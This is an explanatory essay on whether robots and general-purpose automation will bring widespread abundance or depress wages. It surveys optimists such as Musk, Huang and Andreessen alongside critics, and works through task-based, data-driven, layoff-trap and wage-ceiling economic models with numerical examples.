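# Robots and Jobs: The Long-Run Abundance Argument and Its Critics

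## What the abundance argument claims

The abundance argument is that robots will make goods and services so plentiful, and create so much new work, that people in general end up better off. A robot here is a machine that acts on the physical world with some autonomy. The older kind is the industrial robot, a programmable arm that repeats a motion on a production line. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) dates the first one to 1961, when a machine called Unimate began pulling hot metal parts from a press at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. The newer goal is a general-purpose robot, usually shaped like a person, that would do many different tasks. Tesla, the car company Elon Musk runs, is trying to build one called Optimus.

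Most people who make the argument expect some disruption before abundance arrives. Critics reply that earlier disruptions hurt workers for decades and that the owners of the machines may keep the gains. They add that, unlike the loom or the tractor, a robot able to do any physical task would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move into.

### The argument at its strongest

Part of the abundance argument is that robots will fill jobs that nobody takes. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told reporters in January 2026 that the world is short of tens of millions of workers and that factories therefore need "AI immigrants", his phrase for robots (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'*). The investor Marc Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion from birth rates. In Lenny Rachitsky's podcast interview *Marc Andreessen* (2026),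 he said that many countries, including China, will lose population over the next century and that immigration will probably fall as well. In his view, robots will therefore arrive "precisely when we actually need them", and the remaining workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount".

The argument also covers work that nobody does today because human labour costs too much. *What will happen to all the jobs* (2026), by the think tank RethinkX, gives some examples: sorting through decades of rubbish in landfills, landscaping neglected land and renovating empty office buildings. Musk gave a grander example in a September 2026 interview, described in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026): "If you want a castle, robots will build you a castle." This is the most attractive part of the argument, since nobody loses a job when robots do work that people were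 never going to do.

The argument holds that prices then fall. Andreessen imagines the price of something falling from $100 today to $10 and later $1, which he compares to "giving everybody a giant raise". Households spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to provide. David George, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, offers farming as the precedent in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026). He writes that roughly a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent did by 2017, yet farm output almost tripled. The people who left farming went into factories, shops, offices and hospitals. George is writing mainly about software, but he expects the same of physical machines: "There's a universe of robotics jobs no one has ever needed."

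### Tasks, wages and shares

Economists usually break this story down into tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, each a single activity. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, orders supplies and schedules appointments. Machines take over individual tasks, and the job disappears only when too few remain to be worth paying a person to do.

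Suppose a warehouse buys robots that unload lorries. It needs fewer people to unload them, and economists call this fall in demand for labour the displacement effect. Unloading now costs less, so delivery gets cheaper. Customers order more, or spend the money they save on other things, and firms hire people for the work robots still can't do. This rise in demand for labour is the productivity effect. New tasks also appear, such as showing a robot how to grip an unfamiliar box. If people do these better than machines, demand for labour rises again, which is called the reinstatement effect. Cheaper delivery and new tasks may not create as much demand for labour as the robots removed.

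Two measures help to show who gains. The real wage is pay measured by what it can buy. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, while the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The two can move in opposite directions. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 45, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 90 and the owners' income rises from 40 to 110. Workers can buy more than before, but their income has grown much less than the owners' income.

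The real wage is the right test for Andreessen's "giant raise", too. Say half of a household's spending goes on things that become 90 percent cheaper, and the other half goes on rent, which stays put. Its cost of living drops by 45 percent. A worker whose pay drops by more than that is poorer, however cheap the gadgets are. (Andreessen expects the price of housing to collapse along with everything else. That is a further prediction, and a bold one, because robots can build houses but can't make more land in the places where people want to live.)

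### Four separate claims

Taken apart, the argument comes to four claims:

1. Output rises a great deal.
2. New work for people appears.
3. Ordinary people share the gain, through wages or in some other way.
4. The disruption is short and bearable.

Establishing one of these claims does not establish the rest, though it is easy to talk as if it did. Ordinary examples show that one can be true while another is false.

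Output can rise without creating new work. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but three jobs are lost. Tawil expects the same result wherever demand is more or less fixed, and shoppers probably won't buy more groceries because the checkout is automated.

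New work can appear without much gain for the people doing it. Autor and Thompson describe what happened to American inventory clerks over about four decades. Software and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left the clerks with counting and stocking. Many more people could now do the job, so employment grew by 175 percent and wages fell by 13 percent. For accounting clerks, computers took over the easy tasks, filing and arithmetic, and left the hard ones, so wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent.

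It can also take a working lifetime for workers to share the gain. Autor and Thompson note that during the Industrial Revolution, productivity surged for five decades before working-class living standards began to rise.

Not all of these claims depend on the ones before them. People could share the gain without any new work if governments taxed the owners of robots and paid everyone an income, or if everyone owned some of the robots. Several of the most vocal optimists rely on something like this, which makes their position very different from Huang's.

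### Who believes which parts

Musk is the clearest case. He predicts "universal high income" and says it isn't clear that money will matter. He expects robots to do the childcare, the teaching and the care of elderly parents. He has also called Tesla's machine a potential "generalized substitute for human labor" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*). A general substitute for labour is close to the opposite of a source of new jobs. Musk is promising income without work, and that income has to come from somebody. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, finds this promise hard to reconcile with Musk's regular complaints about government handouts, most recently about free bread in ancient Rome. Fore adds that Musk keeps pushing back the date of the abundance, and that his $1 trillion Tesla pay package includes a target of a million humanoid robots delivered.

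Huang makes the opposite claim about work, that "having robots will create jobs." He reasons that robots fill the gaps, the economy grows and firms hire. This is plausible, but vacancies depend partly on wages. An employer who can't fill a job at the going wage can offer more, and a robot that fills the job removes the need for a raise. This is a bigger problem for Andreessen's argument. A shrinking population makes workers scarce, but robots that replace the missing workers reduce that scarcity. His "premium" lasts only if robots also make the remaining people's work more valuable. They might, but birth rates aren't evidence that they will.

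Andreessen's better argument concerns the pace of change. He says US productivity growth has run at about a third of its 1870–1940 pace. If AI tripled it, job turnover would return to roughly its level between 1870 and 1930, which people at the time experienced as an age of opportunity. Mass unemployment, he argues, would require productivity growth of 10 to 50 percent a year, far beyond anything on record. If that happened, prices would collapse and a safety net would cost very little, so "there's no scenario in which everybody's just poor". This last step shows that a safety net would be affordable, but economics alone is not enough to predict whether voters and governments would provide one.

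George concedes "painful transitions" and supports retraining. In *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI, but grants that this doesn't make George wrong. Lichtenberg's more useful point is that workers bear the risk of a mistake. They find new roles in time if the optimists are right, but if governments wrongly believe the optimists, millions of displaced workers fall back on a safety net that nobody designed for them.

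RethinkX expects abundance but doesn't expect jobs to last. It forecasts three stages. Robots first take dangerous, dull or hard-to-fill tasks, which creates what RethinkX calls a false impression that they only help people do their jobs. As they get cheaper and more capable, they displace workers on a large scale. Finally, they take on work that was never economical before, like the landfills. RethinkX compares this to the arrival of the car, which cut the horse's share of road travel from most of it to a tiny fraction in fifteen years, "except this time, we humans are the horses". It advises protecting people rather than their jobs.

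The economists are harder to classify. Tawil sorts the debate over AI and work into three camps and puts both Andreessen and David Autor, the MIT labour economist, among the "excited", but their views on the four claims differ considerably. Andreessen calls the spread of the gains "a straightforward mechanical process". Autor and Thompson are confident that new kinds of expertise will emerge, but they warn that these usually benefit different people from those who lost out, and may not come fast enough to offset the losses. Autor, quoted by Lichtenberg, calls his hopes about the middle class "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible." Autor and Thompson also take seriously a future in which machines strip human expertise of its economic value. In that future, they worry less about output than about how people would get an income and whether democracy would hold up.

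Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, focuses on the transition. In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she asks, "how painful is it going to be?"

The economist Anton Korinek is the most worried of the group, but his worry depends on researchers building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. If they succeed, he does not expect workers to benefit in the end the way they did from the Industrial Revolution. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Musk also predicts that work will be "optional", according to the Oman Observer article, but he means that people will be free not to work, while Korinek means that the economy will be able to do without workers. Both could be describing the same world, and the difference between them is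 claim 3. Robots matter a good deal to Korinek's version because these discussions usually treat physical work as safe from AI. Tawil, for example, lists construction and food service workers among those likely to be safe for the immediate future, partly because it is hard to put AI into a working body.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts both the premise and the conclusion. Tawil quotes him saying that neither theory nor data support "exuberant forecasts" of quick productivity gains from generative AI. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, he and Simon Johnson set out his longer-standing view that technology doesn't follow a fixed path. They argue that companies and governments choose whether to build machines that replace people or tools that make people more useful, and that this choice affects wages.

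### The lump-of-labour fallacy

George's essay relies on an old economic argument against the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The phrase goes back to the economist D. F. Schloss, who used it to criticise workers who deliberately held back their output to make the work last. The belief is mistaken because people's wants grow as they get richer, and the farm workers' grandchildren did find other work.

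Almost nobody in this dispute commits the fallacy. Autor and Thompson explicitly reject it. RethinkX rejects it too ("The work itself does not run out") but still expects most jobs to go, because robots will do the extra work. Refuting the fallacy therefore shows that there will be plenty of work, but not whether people or robots will do it.

Rejecting the lump-of-labour fallacy does even less to show that ordinary people will share the gain, because the fallacy concerns the amount of work, not the wage. Suppose a robot sorts rubbish as well as a person and costs $5 an hour. Even if demand for sorted rubbish were endless, no employer with access to enough of these robots would pay a person more than $5 an hour to do it. The owner of the robots might do very well. Alexander makes a related point: if the economy as a whole stopped needing paid workers, no firm could tell from its own accounts.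 Each firm would see its wage bill fall, but only the combined accounts would show that those wages were also other firms' sales.

Downes (2026), replying to George, objects that, historically, scarcity persisted as wealth grew because the wealth was not shared. George's answer is that the newly rich must spend their money somewhere, and that their spending created whole service industries and pushed up median wages. That answer works as long as the rich buy services from people, but robots that can cook, clean and look after children would compete with those workers.

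George's favourite example is US travel agencies, which employ about half as many people as in 2000. Their average weekly earnings have risen from 87 percent of the overall average to 99 percent, but that figure covers only the agents who are still there. George infers that the others found work elsewhere, because the share of the population with a job, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000. He may be right, but an economy-wide employment rate can't show what the new jobs paid.

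## How automation changes wages while people still do some tasks

The displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects move wages in different directions, so whether pay rises or falls depends on their relative sizes. Daron Acemoglu and his frequent coauthor Pascual Restrepo put all three into one model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and simplified it in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Economists still build on the model, including some who reached very different conclusions in 2026 about how workers will fare.

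### The task model

We can picture everything the economy does as a line of tasks running from N − 1 to N. The line is always one unit long, so a stretch of 0.1 is a tenth of all tasks. Machines do the tasks below a point called I and people do the tasks above it, so people's share of tasks is N − I.

In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, whatever it costs. If people do 60 percent of the tasks, they receive 60 percent of the income, so the labour share is N − I. Call national output Y and the number of workers L. Workers together earn (N − I) × Y, and dividing by L gives the wage:

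w = (N − I) × Y / L

The wage is the labour share times output per worker. Automation moves I up the line, which shrinks the labour share (the displacement effect). If the machines are cheaper than the people, it also raises output per worker (the productivity effect). The wage rises only if output per worker grows proportionally more than the labour share shrinks.

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 0.6, so the average wage is $60,000. Robots then take over a tenth of all tasks, and the labour share drops to 0.5. Output per worker now has to rise 20 percent, to $120,000, to keep the wage at $60,000. If it reaches only $110,000, the wage falls to $55,000, while at $130,000 the wage rises to $65,000. A 10 percent gain in productivity can therefore accompany an 8 percent pay cut, so a productivity gain alone does not prove that workers will benefit.

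New tasks raise N. Because the line's length is fixed, adding tasks at the top removes the oldest ones, which machines were already doing, from the bottom. Suppose N starts at 1 and I at 0.4. Automation moves I to 0.5, and then new tasks move N to 1.1. People now do everything from 0.5 to 1.1, so the labour share is back at 0.6. With output per worker at $110,000, the wage is $66,000, higher than before the robots came. This is the reinstatement effect, and the abundance argument in its most precise form. As machines take over tasks at the bottom, people move into new ones at the top, and pay grows with output as long as N keeps up with I.

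### So-so technologies

The cheaper the robot is relative to the person, the more output per worker rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so" technologies when they are just good enough to displace workers but save their employers little.

Suppose robots take over 1 percent of all tasks, a smaller step than in the last example, and the labour share drops from 0.60 to 0.59. By itself, this drop cuts wages by 1.7 percent. If the robots do the work 10 percent more cheaply than people did, the economy saves about 0.1 percent of its income, and wages still fall by 1.6 percent. If they do it 90 percent more cheaply, output rises by about 2.3 percent, partly because buyers want far more of the work at that price, and wages rise by 0.6 percent. With the total stock of machines held fixed, wages break even at a saving of about 81 percent. Workers in general therefore have more to fear from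 robots that are only slightly cheaper than people than from robots that are far cheaper.

This is a short-run result because it holds the stock of machines fixed. If robots are profitable, investors build more of them, which raises output per worker further. Suppose they keep building until the return on machines falls to its original level. Competition keeps the price of goods equal to the cost of making them. Since machines cost the same to rent as before and some tasks have become cheaper, wages have to rise to absorb the saving. Even robots that save only 10 percent would eventually raise wages by about 0.2 percent. Workers would first take a cut eight times as large, and the equation doesn't show how many years would pass before wages rose.

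### Whether the automating industry keeps its workers

The wage equation covers the whole economy. In a single industry, employment equals the number of units sold times the labour in each unit. When robots cut the labour per unit, employment grows only if sales rise by more than enough to offset the reduction.

Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make 10,000 tables a year, and robots halve the labour needed for each table. Sales must then double to 20,000 for the factory to still need 100 people. If the lower price raises sales to 25,000, it needs 125 people, but if sales rise to only 14,000, it needs 70.

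People often shorten this rule to "employment grows if demand is elastic", meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by more than 1 percent. The shortcut works only when the price falls as much as the labour per unit does. Usually it falls less, because the price of a table also covers the wood and the robots. If halving the labour cuts the price by 30 percent, sales double only if each 1 percent off the price adds about 1.9 percent to sales. If the price falls by just 5 percent, the figure is above 13, and demand for very few products is that responsive. A so-so technology, of which Tawil's checkout kiosks are an extreme case, is therefore bad for jobs inside the industry too, because it removes workers without giving customers much reason to buy more.

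Mechanised industries have added jobs at some times and lost them at others. The money that customers save on tables can support jobs elsewhere, but the 30 people who lost their jobs at the factory may have to learn a new trade or move to another town to get one.

### Where new tasks come from

The hopeful version of the model depends on N rising, so it matters why new tasks appear and why they should suit people.

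Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks for people appear because creating them is profitable. In a plain-language brief of the same name, *The Race between man and machine* (2018), they write that automation raises productivity more than wages, which makes labour cheap relative to what it produces. Firms then have more reason to develop products and methods that use people. This incentive grows if automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. If new tasks are created faster, labour becomes expensive again and firms go back to automating. In the 2018 article, both kinds of invention can continue together on a stable path.

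The brief itself says there is "no guarantee" that the pull is strong enough to produce this result. In an earlier working paper by the same authors, *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), the stable path also depends on the cost of renting machines. If that cost is low enough compared with wages, the economy ends up automating every task.

The profit argument has further problems. An inventor choosing between a design that uses people and one that uses robots compares their costs. Even if labour has become cheap by past standards, the inventor has no reason to return to it if robots have become cheap faster. The correction also depends on low pay, because labour has to become cheap before anyone invents new uses for it and stay cheap until the inventions are ready. And a strong incentive to find tasks that use labour doesn't ensure that there are good ones to find.

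Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is weaker on why new tasks should suit people, because it assumes that they do. In the model, people's advantage over machines is greatest at the top of the line, where new tasks arrive. This is reasonable for industrial robots, because an engineer has to program the arm's movements in advance, and nobody can do that for work that nobody has done yet. A general-purpose robot is supposed to overcome this limit. If it can learn an unfamiliar job from a few demonstrations, being new protects a task only until someone has given those demonstrations. Whether new tasks will still suit people is probably the most important disagreement in the debate. Counts of new occupations are better evidence on it than any equation, although they describe a period before such robots existed.

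### Machines that learn from the work

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which people's work reduces their own advantage over machines. Machines need data to do a task, and those data come from people or machines doing it, as when self-driving cars cover miles or surgeons are filmed operating. The more a task is done, the better machines get at it. Data never wear out, but each addition helps less than the one before. In the paper's numerical illustrations, doubling the data on a task makes machines about 15 percent more productive at it. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, the machine or the person. The model leaves out unemployment, so any harm to workers appears in their wages.

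In the long run, those wages depend on how easily buyers can swap one task for another, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 5 means that if one task becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, buyers cut their relative use of it by about 5 percent. In the paper's illustrations, when the elasticity is 5 or below, machines end up doing nearly all tasks, and wages rise for a while and then stagnate. When it is above 5, automation stops before machines take over nearly all tasks, and wages grow without limit, provided that tasks differ enough in how much machines learn from the data.

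Farboodi and colleagues argue that machines take over more tasks when those tasks can't stand in for each other. They agree that such tasks would protect workers if machines' abilities were fixed, because a house needs plumbing however good robots are at welding. But plumbers keep working, and every job they do adds to the data that machines learn from, so labour "trains its own replacement". When tasks can easily replace each other, firms instead concentrate their machines on the few tasks the machines already do best. Most new data then concern those tasks, and people keep the others.

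The good outcome for wages is fragile, however, because it depends on two conditions. The first is an elasticity above 5, which is very high. It is hard to believe that more welding could make up for missing plumbing to that extent. The second is that data from one task are no use for any other. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if machines at every task can learn, at least indirectly, from every other task, the economy moves towards full automation however substitutable the tasks are. In their model, full automation means stagnant wages again. Companies building general-purpose robots are working hard to make data useful across tasks, since a robot that has learned to fold shirts should then need fewer examples to learn to fold towels.

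The process could be slow. People's share of tasks falls quickly at first, then so gradually that, with the same numbers, each halving takes about fifteen times as long as all the time before it. If the share had halved by year 10, it would halve again around year 160. That calculation keeps the stock of machines fixed. In a version of the model where households can save and invest in more machines, output grows explosively, but long-run wages still stagnate. People who own machines would do extremely well in that economy, while people who live on their wages would see none of the later growth.

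The main model keeps the set of tasks fixed, so it can't test the reinstatement effect directly, but the paper's conclusion sketches what new tasks would do. People might have an advantage at first, because no data exist yet, and lose it as data accumulate. Or machines might be competent almost immediately, because the new task resembles older ones. Which happens depends on how quickly new tasks arrive. If they arrive quickly, the tasks most similar to them are also recent, so there is little data on any of them and people keep the work for longer. If they arrive slowly, machines have already learned most of what they need. A single burst of new occupations therefore wouldn't be enough to protect wages; new tasks would have to keep arriving faster than machines learn them.

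### More robots in an ageing economy

Wages can rise without any new tasks if machines and people are not too similar. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) works out how similar they can be for this to hold. The model has workers and retirees, and its firms use labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and a separate kind that Yango calls AI capital. The paper is mainly about AI, but Yango cites growth in the world's stock of industrial robots as one reason for treating this capital separately.

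Yango sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital at 2 and calculates the effect of giving firms 10 percent more of this capital while everything else they use stays the same. Output rises by 1.38 percent and the labour share falls by 1.03 percent of its previous level. The wage rises by 0.35 percent, about a quarter as much as output. As in the task model, the wage equals the labour share times output per worker, so its percentage rise is the rise in output minus the fall in the labour share.

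More AI capital lowers the labour share when the elasticity is above 1, and it also lowers the wage when the elasticity is above about 3.03. Between these values, automation raises pay but shifts income towards owners, so an optimist who claims the first and a critic who claims the second are both right.

| Elasticity between labour and AI capital | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rises | Rises |
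| Between 1 and about 3.03 | Rises | Falls |
| Above about 3.03 | Falls | Falls |

Yango considers an elasticity of 2 a cautious choice, because estimates for capital and labour run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates come from past machinery, which could replace people in only a narrow range of activities, and Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce. The elasticity between human labour and a machine designed to do whatever a person does could well be above 3. Yango calls values that high implausible, which seems too confident for a general-purpose robot.

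The model also bears on Andreessen's claim that ageing will put workers at a premium. When people expect to live longer, they save more for retirement, and their savings pay for more buildings and machines. Wages peak about 0.14 percent higher after a small rise in life expectancy, compared with about 0.03 percent after an equally small improvement in AI. Ageing therefore raises wages in the model, but it does so through extra saving, which requires workers to consume less at first. Ageing also lowers savers' returns, while better AI raises them. In practice, lower returns would make it cheaper to finance robots that compete with the workers Andreessen expects to be scarce.

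### The layoff trap

The arguments so far have assumed that displaced workers find other work at some wage and that somebody buys what the machines produce. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) drops the first assumption and examines what happens to the second. Alexander worried that no firm could see from its own accounts that its customers' wages were disappearing. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate too much even though they all see this perfectly. The paper is about AI, but the same economics applies to robots.

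Suppose seven identical firms sell in one market. A person costs $100 per task and a machine costs $30, so replacing the person saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so each loses $70 per task. Workers spend half their income in this market, so each displaced worker spends $35 less on the firms' products. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5 in sales.

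Installing the machines also costs money, and each task is harder to automate than the last. Suppose the installation cost per task starts at zero and rises by $1 with each percent of tasks the firm automates. A firm acting alone weighs its $70 saving against its $5 loss, so it keeps automating until installation costs $65, at 65 percent of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 loss and stop at 35 percent.

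Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these numbers for illustration. At 35 percent automation, each firm's profit is about $6.10 per task position higher than with no automation. At 65 percent it is only about $1.60 higher, so the owners lose most of their gain, and workers' total income falls by 45.5 percent instead of 24.5 percent. No firm can do better by holding back on its own, because it would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would also give up its own savings. More competitors make the problem worse, since each then bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop at 35 percent.

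Many economists would reply that wages and prices correct this. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall, so firms save less by replacing people and do less of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on a similar correction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add falling wages to their model and find that automation does slow down. But at any wage, each of the seven firms still bears only a seventh of the spending it destroys. With the numbers above, the excess automation disappears only when the wage has dropped from $100 to about $31.60, almost the cost of the machine. They call this outcome a "Pyrrhic resolution".

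The point about prices is harder to answer. In the basic model, firms make and sell as much after the layoffs as before but at a lower price, so part of what they lose goes to their customers. The paper also considers machines that produce more than people do. It acknowledges that its monetary measures then understate how much more people can consume, and it doesn't claim that better AI lowers welfare overall.

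In the basic model, lower prices still don't make up for the workers' lost income. Prices fall by the same percentage as total spending in the market. Because workers aren't the only buyers, that fall must be smaller than the 45.5 percent drop in their income. As a group, they can afford less even of the goods that have become cheaper, and other buyers get more of them.

Some of those buyers could be the firms' owners, spending their profits. The paper finds that this helps only to a limited extent. If owners spent half of their profits in this market, each firm would still automate about 61 percent of its tasks, because it would still share most of the lost spending with its rivals.

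The model's weakness is that it contains a single market and treats money spent anywhere else as gone. In a real economy, other firms receive that money, including the ones that build robots. The paper argues that a model with several markets would look worse, because layoffs in one would reduce spending in all of them. That may be right, but the paper doesn't model it, and the owners' money would also reach every market. A government or central bank can also respond to a general shortage of spending.

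The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that displaced workers recover only 30 percent of their lost pay. If they recovered all of it, the excess automation would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend a figure below 100 percent by citing research showing that many workers who lost their jobs in the past earned less for years afterwards. They call the trap a "structural vulnerability" and accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for it to appear in the data.

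If the trap is real, some popular remedies would not fix it. A universal basic income would support people who lose their jobs, but each firm would still gain $70 and lose $5 by replacing a worker, so layoffs would continue at the same rate. A tax on profits wouldn't change the decision either. Retraining would help to the extent that it raised the 30 percent figure. The paper recommends taxing each automated task by the amount of damage the firm does to its rivals. In this example, the tax would be $30 and would bring automation down to 35 percent. Tax officials would have to work out which tasks a firm had automated, and if only one country introduced the tax, firms might move their machines abroad.

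## What happens to wages if robots can do almost all work

The $5 robot that sorts rubbish as well as a person puts a ceiling on the wage for that work. Most jobs today have no such ceiling, because no robot can do them at any price. If robots could do almost everything, such ceilings would limit pay in most of the economy.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose a general-purpose robot costs $50,000, lasts five years and works 6,000 hours a year, about three times as many as a full-time employee. To recover the price with 10 percent interest, its owner has to earn about $13,200 a year from it, or $2.20 an hour. Power and upkeep add $2 an hour, so the robot costs about $4.20 an hour. If it works as fast and as well as a person, nobody competing with it can earn more than that. If it works as well but half as fast, the most a person can earn is $8.40 an hour. This assumes that employers can get as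 many robots as they want. While robots are scarce, their owners can charge more for them, so people competing with them can earn more too.

A worker whose wage falls from $25 an hour to $4.20 loses 83 percent of their pay in dollars, but robots also make goods cheaper. At the old wage, a garden fence that needs four hours of labour and $20 of timber costs $120, or 4.8 hours' pay. If robots do the labour at $4.20 an hour, the fence costs $36.80, which is 69 percent less, but the worker now needs 8.8 hours to earn that much. The fence would again cost 4.8 hours' pay only if timber also became 83 percent cheaper.

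Workers can get richer in two ways. Other costs, such as timber, can fall faster than their pay. Or robots can be worse at the worker's own job than at making the things the worker buys. For example, if timber is cheap, someone whose wage ceiling is $8.40 an hour can earn enough to buy the fence in 2.4 hours. So we can't tell from the ceiling alone whether workers get richer or poorer.

### Why wages might still rise

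Caselli and Manning, two economists at the London School of Economics, give the most optimistic answer. In *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), they show that under plausible assumptions new technology raises the average real wage. Their proof is in a 2017 discussion paper of the same name.

They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that competition keeps prices equal to costs, and that savers will supply any amount of capital at a constant interest rate. They then compare the economy before and after the new technology, once it has settled down. In the simplest version, with a single good,

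wages = output − (interest + depreciation) × capital

Suppose each worker produces 100 a year using machines worth 300. Machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and investors want 5 percent interest, so machine owners receive 30 and workers receive 70. A new technology then raises output to 110 with the same amount of capital. Machine owners can't claim the extra 10, because anybody can build more machines and rent them out at the usual rate. Firms can't keep it as profit, because rivals would undercut them. It therefore goes to labour, the one input nobody can produce more of, and wages rise to 80. If firms then install more machines, the owners receive only what those machines add to output, so wages don't fall. Labour's share of output can still fall, since the stock of capital may grow faster than wages.

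In an economy with many goods, the average wage is certain to rise only if machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning cite data showing that they have become cheaper. But the average can rise while many workers lose out, and under the theorem some kinds of labour could become worthless. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations, because pay gaps between jobs then stay fixed and all wages rise together. That assumption is reasonable for people choosing a career at 18, but not for a lorry driver of 55.

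### Land, monopoly and interest rates

The theorem works because labour is the only scarce input. If robots needed some rare mineral, its owners could take the extra 10 instead. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that space and energy could also stay scarce. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that now goes to owners of natural resources at around 5 percent, with few signs of a rebound. They expect it to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

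The theorem can hold even when firms have monopoly power. Caselli and Manning find that at least one group of workers still gains if firms charge more than their costs, as long as the mark-up stays constant. Increasing returns, where big firms produce more cheaply, needn't hurt workers either if new firms can enter freely and set-up costs use the same mix of inputs as running costs. But workers can lose if technology raises the mark-up. For example, if the only supplier of robot software charges a fee that takes 15 of the 110, wages fall to 65. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models such a fee as about an eighth of national output, rising to a quarter if the supplier's power grows with automation and to nearly half in the extreme case.

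A rise in interest rates could also lower wages. If the interest rate goes from 5 to 10 percent, capital takes 45 of the 110 and wages again fall to 65. The Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, a set of slides on this result, points out that workers are then hurt by too little investment in machines, not too much. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would push interest rates up, but general-purpose robots provide one. In the past, investing in more machines became less profitable as the workers to run them ran short. Robots that run and build other machines remove this limit, and Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent.

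The theorem also doesn't cover the most extreme case, in which robots are identical to people and labour is no longer scarce. Caselli and Manning find that wages and prices would then both fall to zero, which they call "total abundance", and they accept that their method can't describe the transition to that point. Their result is therefore good evidence about the effects of robots that do many things well, but it is much weaker if robots can do everything.

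### Models in which pay falls

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents a model in which better machines leave almost everyone worse off because the supply of savings is limited. People live for two periods. The young are unskilled and save part of their wages to pay for machines and their own training. The old are skilled and own the machines, which compete with the young.

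Sachs and Kotlikoff suppose that machines suddenly become ten times as productive. Output rises, but the wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53. The young then save less, so the next generation starts out with fewer machines and fewer skills, which pushes its wages down further. Only the generation that is old when the machines improve is better off, and every later one is worse off. This happens only if machines replace unskilled workers easily enough. For instance, if skilled workers earn half of all income and the elasticity of substitution between their work and everything else is 1, the elasticity between machines and unskilled workers must be above 2.

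The misery is avoidable, because the economy could produce enough for everyone to gain. A government could tax the generation that gains and give some of the money to the young. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that in some versions of the model, small improvements in robots hurt later generations while large ones help them. Similarly, in the task model, so-so technologies do more harm than very good ones.

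Berg, Buffie and Zanna reached a less gloomy result in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), using a model in which only capital owners and skilled workers save. In their main case, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, though that can take generations, and inequality worsens.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that the effect on wages depends on how complex human tasks can get. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. If there are always enough tasks still too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before machines reach that limit if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks with too little capital to work with.

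Korinek puts illustrative dates on these cases in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the case without a limit, output grows by about 2 percent a year. The other two reach full automation within 20 years and within 5 years. The dates follow the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI, so they are assumptions, not results of the model.

### Rising pay with a vanishing share

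In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who built the task model with Acemoglu, finds that workers could earn more in total even as their share of income goes to zero. He assumes that computers can do all work, controlling machines for physical tasks, and that computing power grows without limit. A person's wage then can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. This is the same limit as the $4.20 ceiling, with computing power in place of the robot.

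In a hypothetical economy, each of 100 workers does work that would otherwise require one unit of computing power, worth $40,000 a year. If the economy also has 100 units of computing power, output is $8 million and labour gets half. If it has 9,900 units, output is $400 million and labour gets 1 percent. Each worker earns $40,000 in both cases.

Restrepo argues that total wages would still be higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If the market didn't pay them at least that much, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

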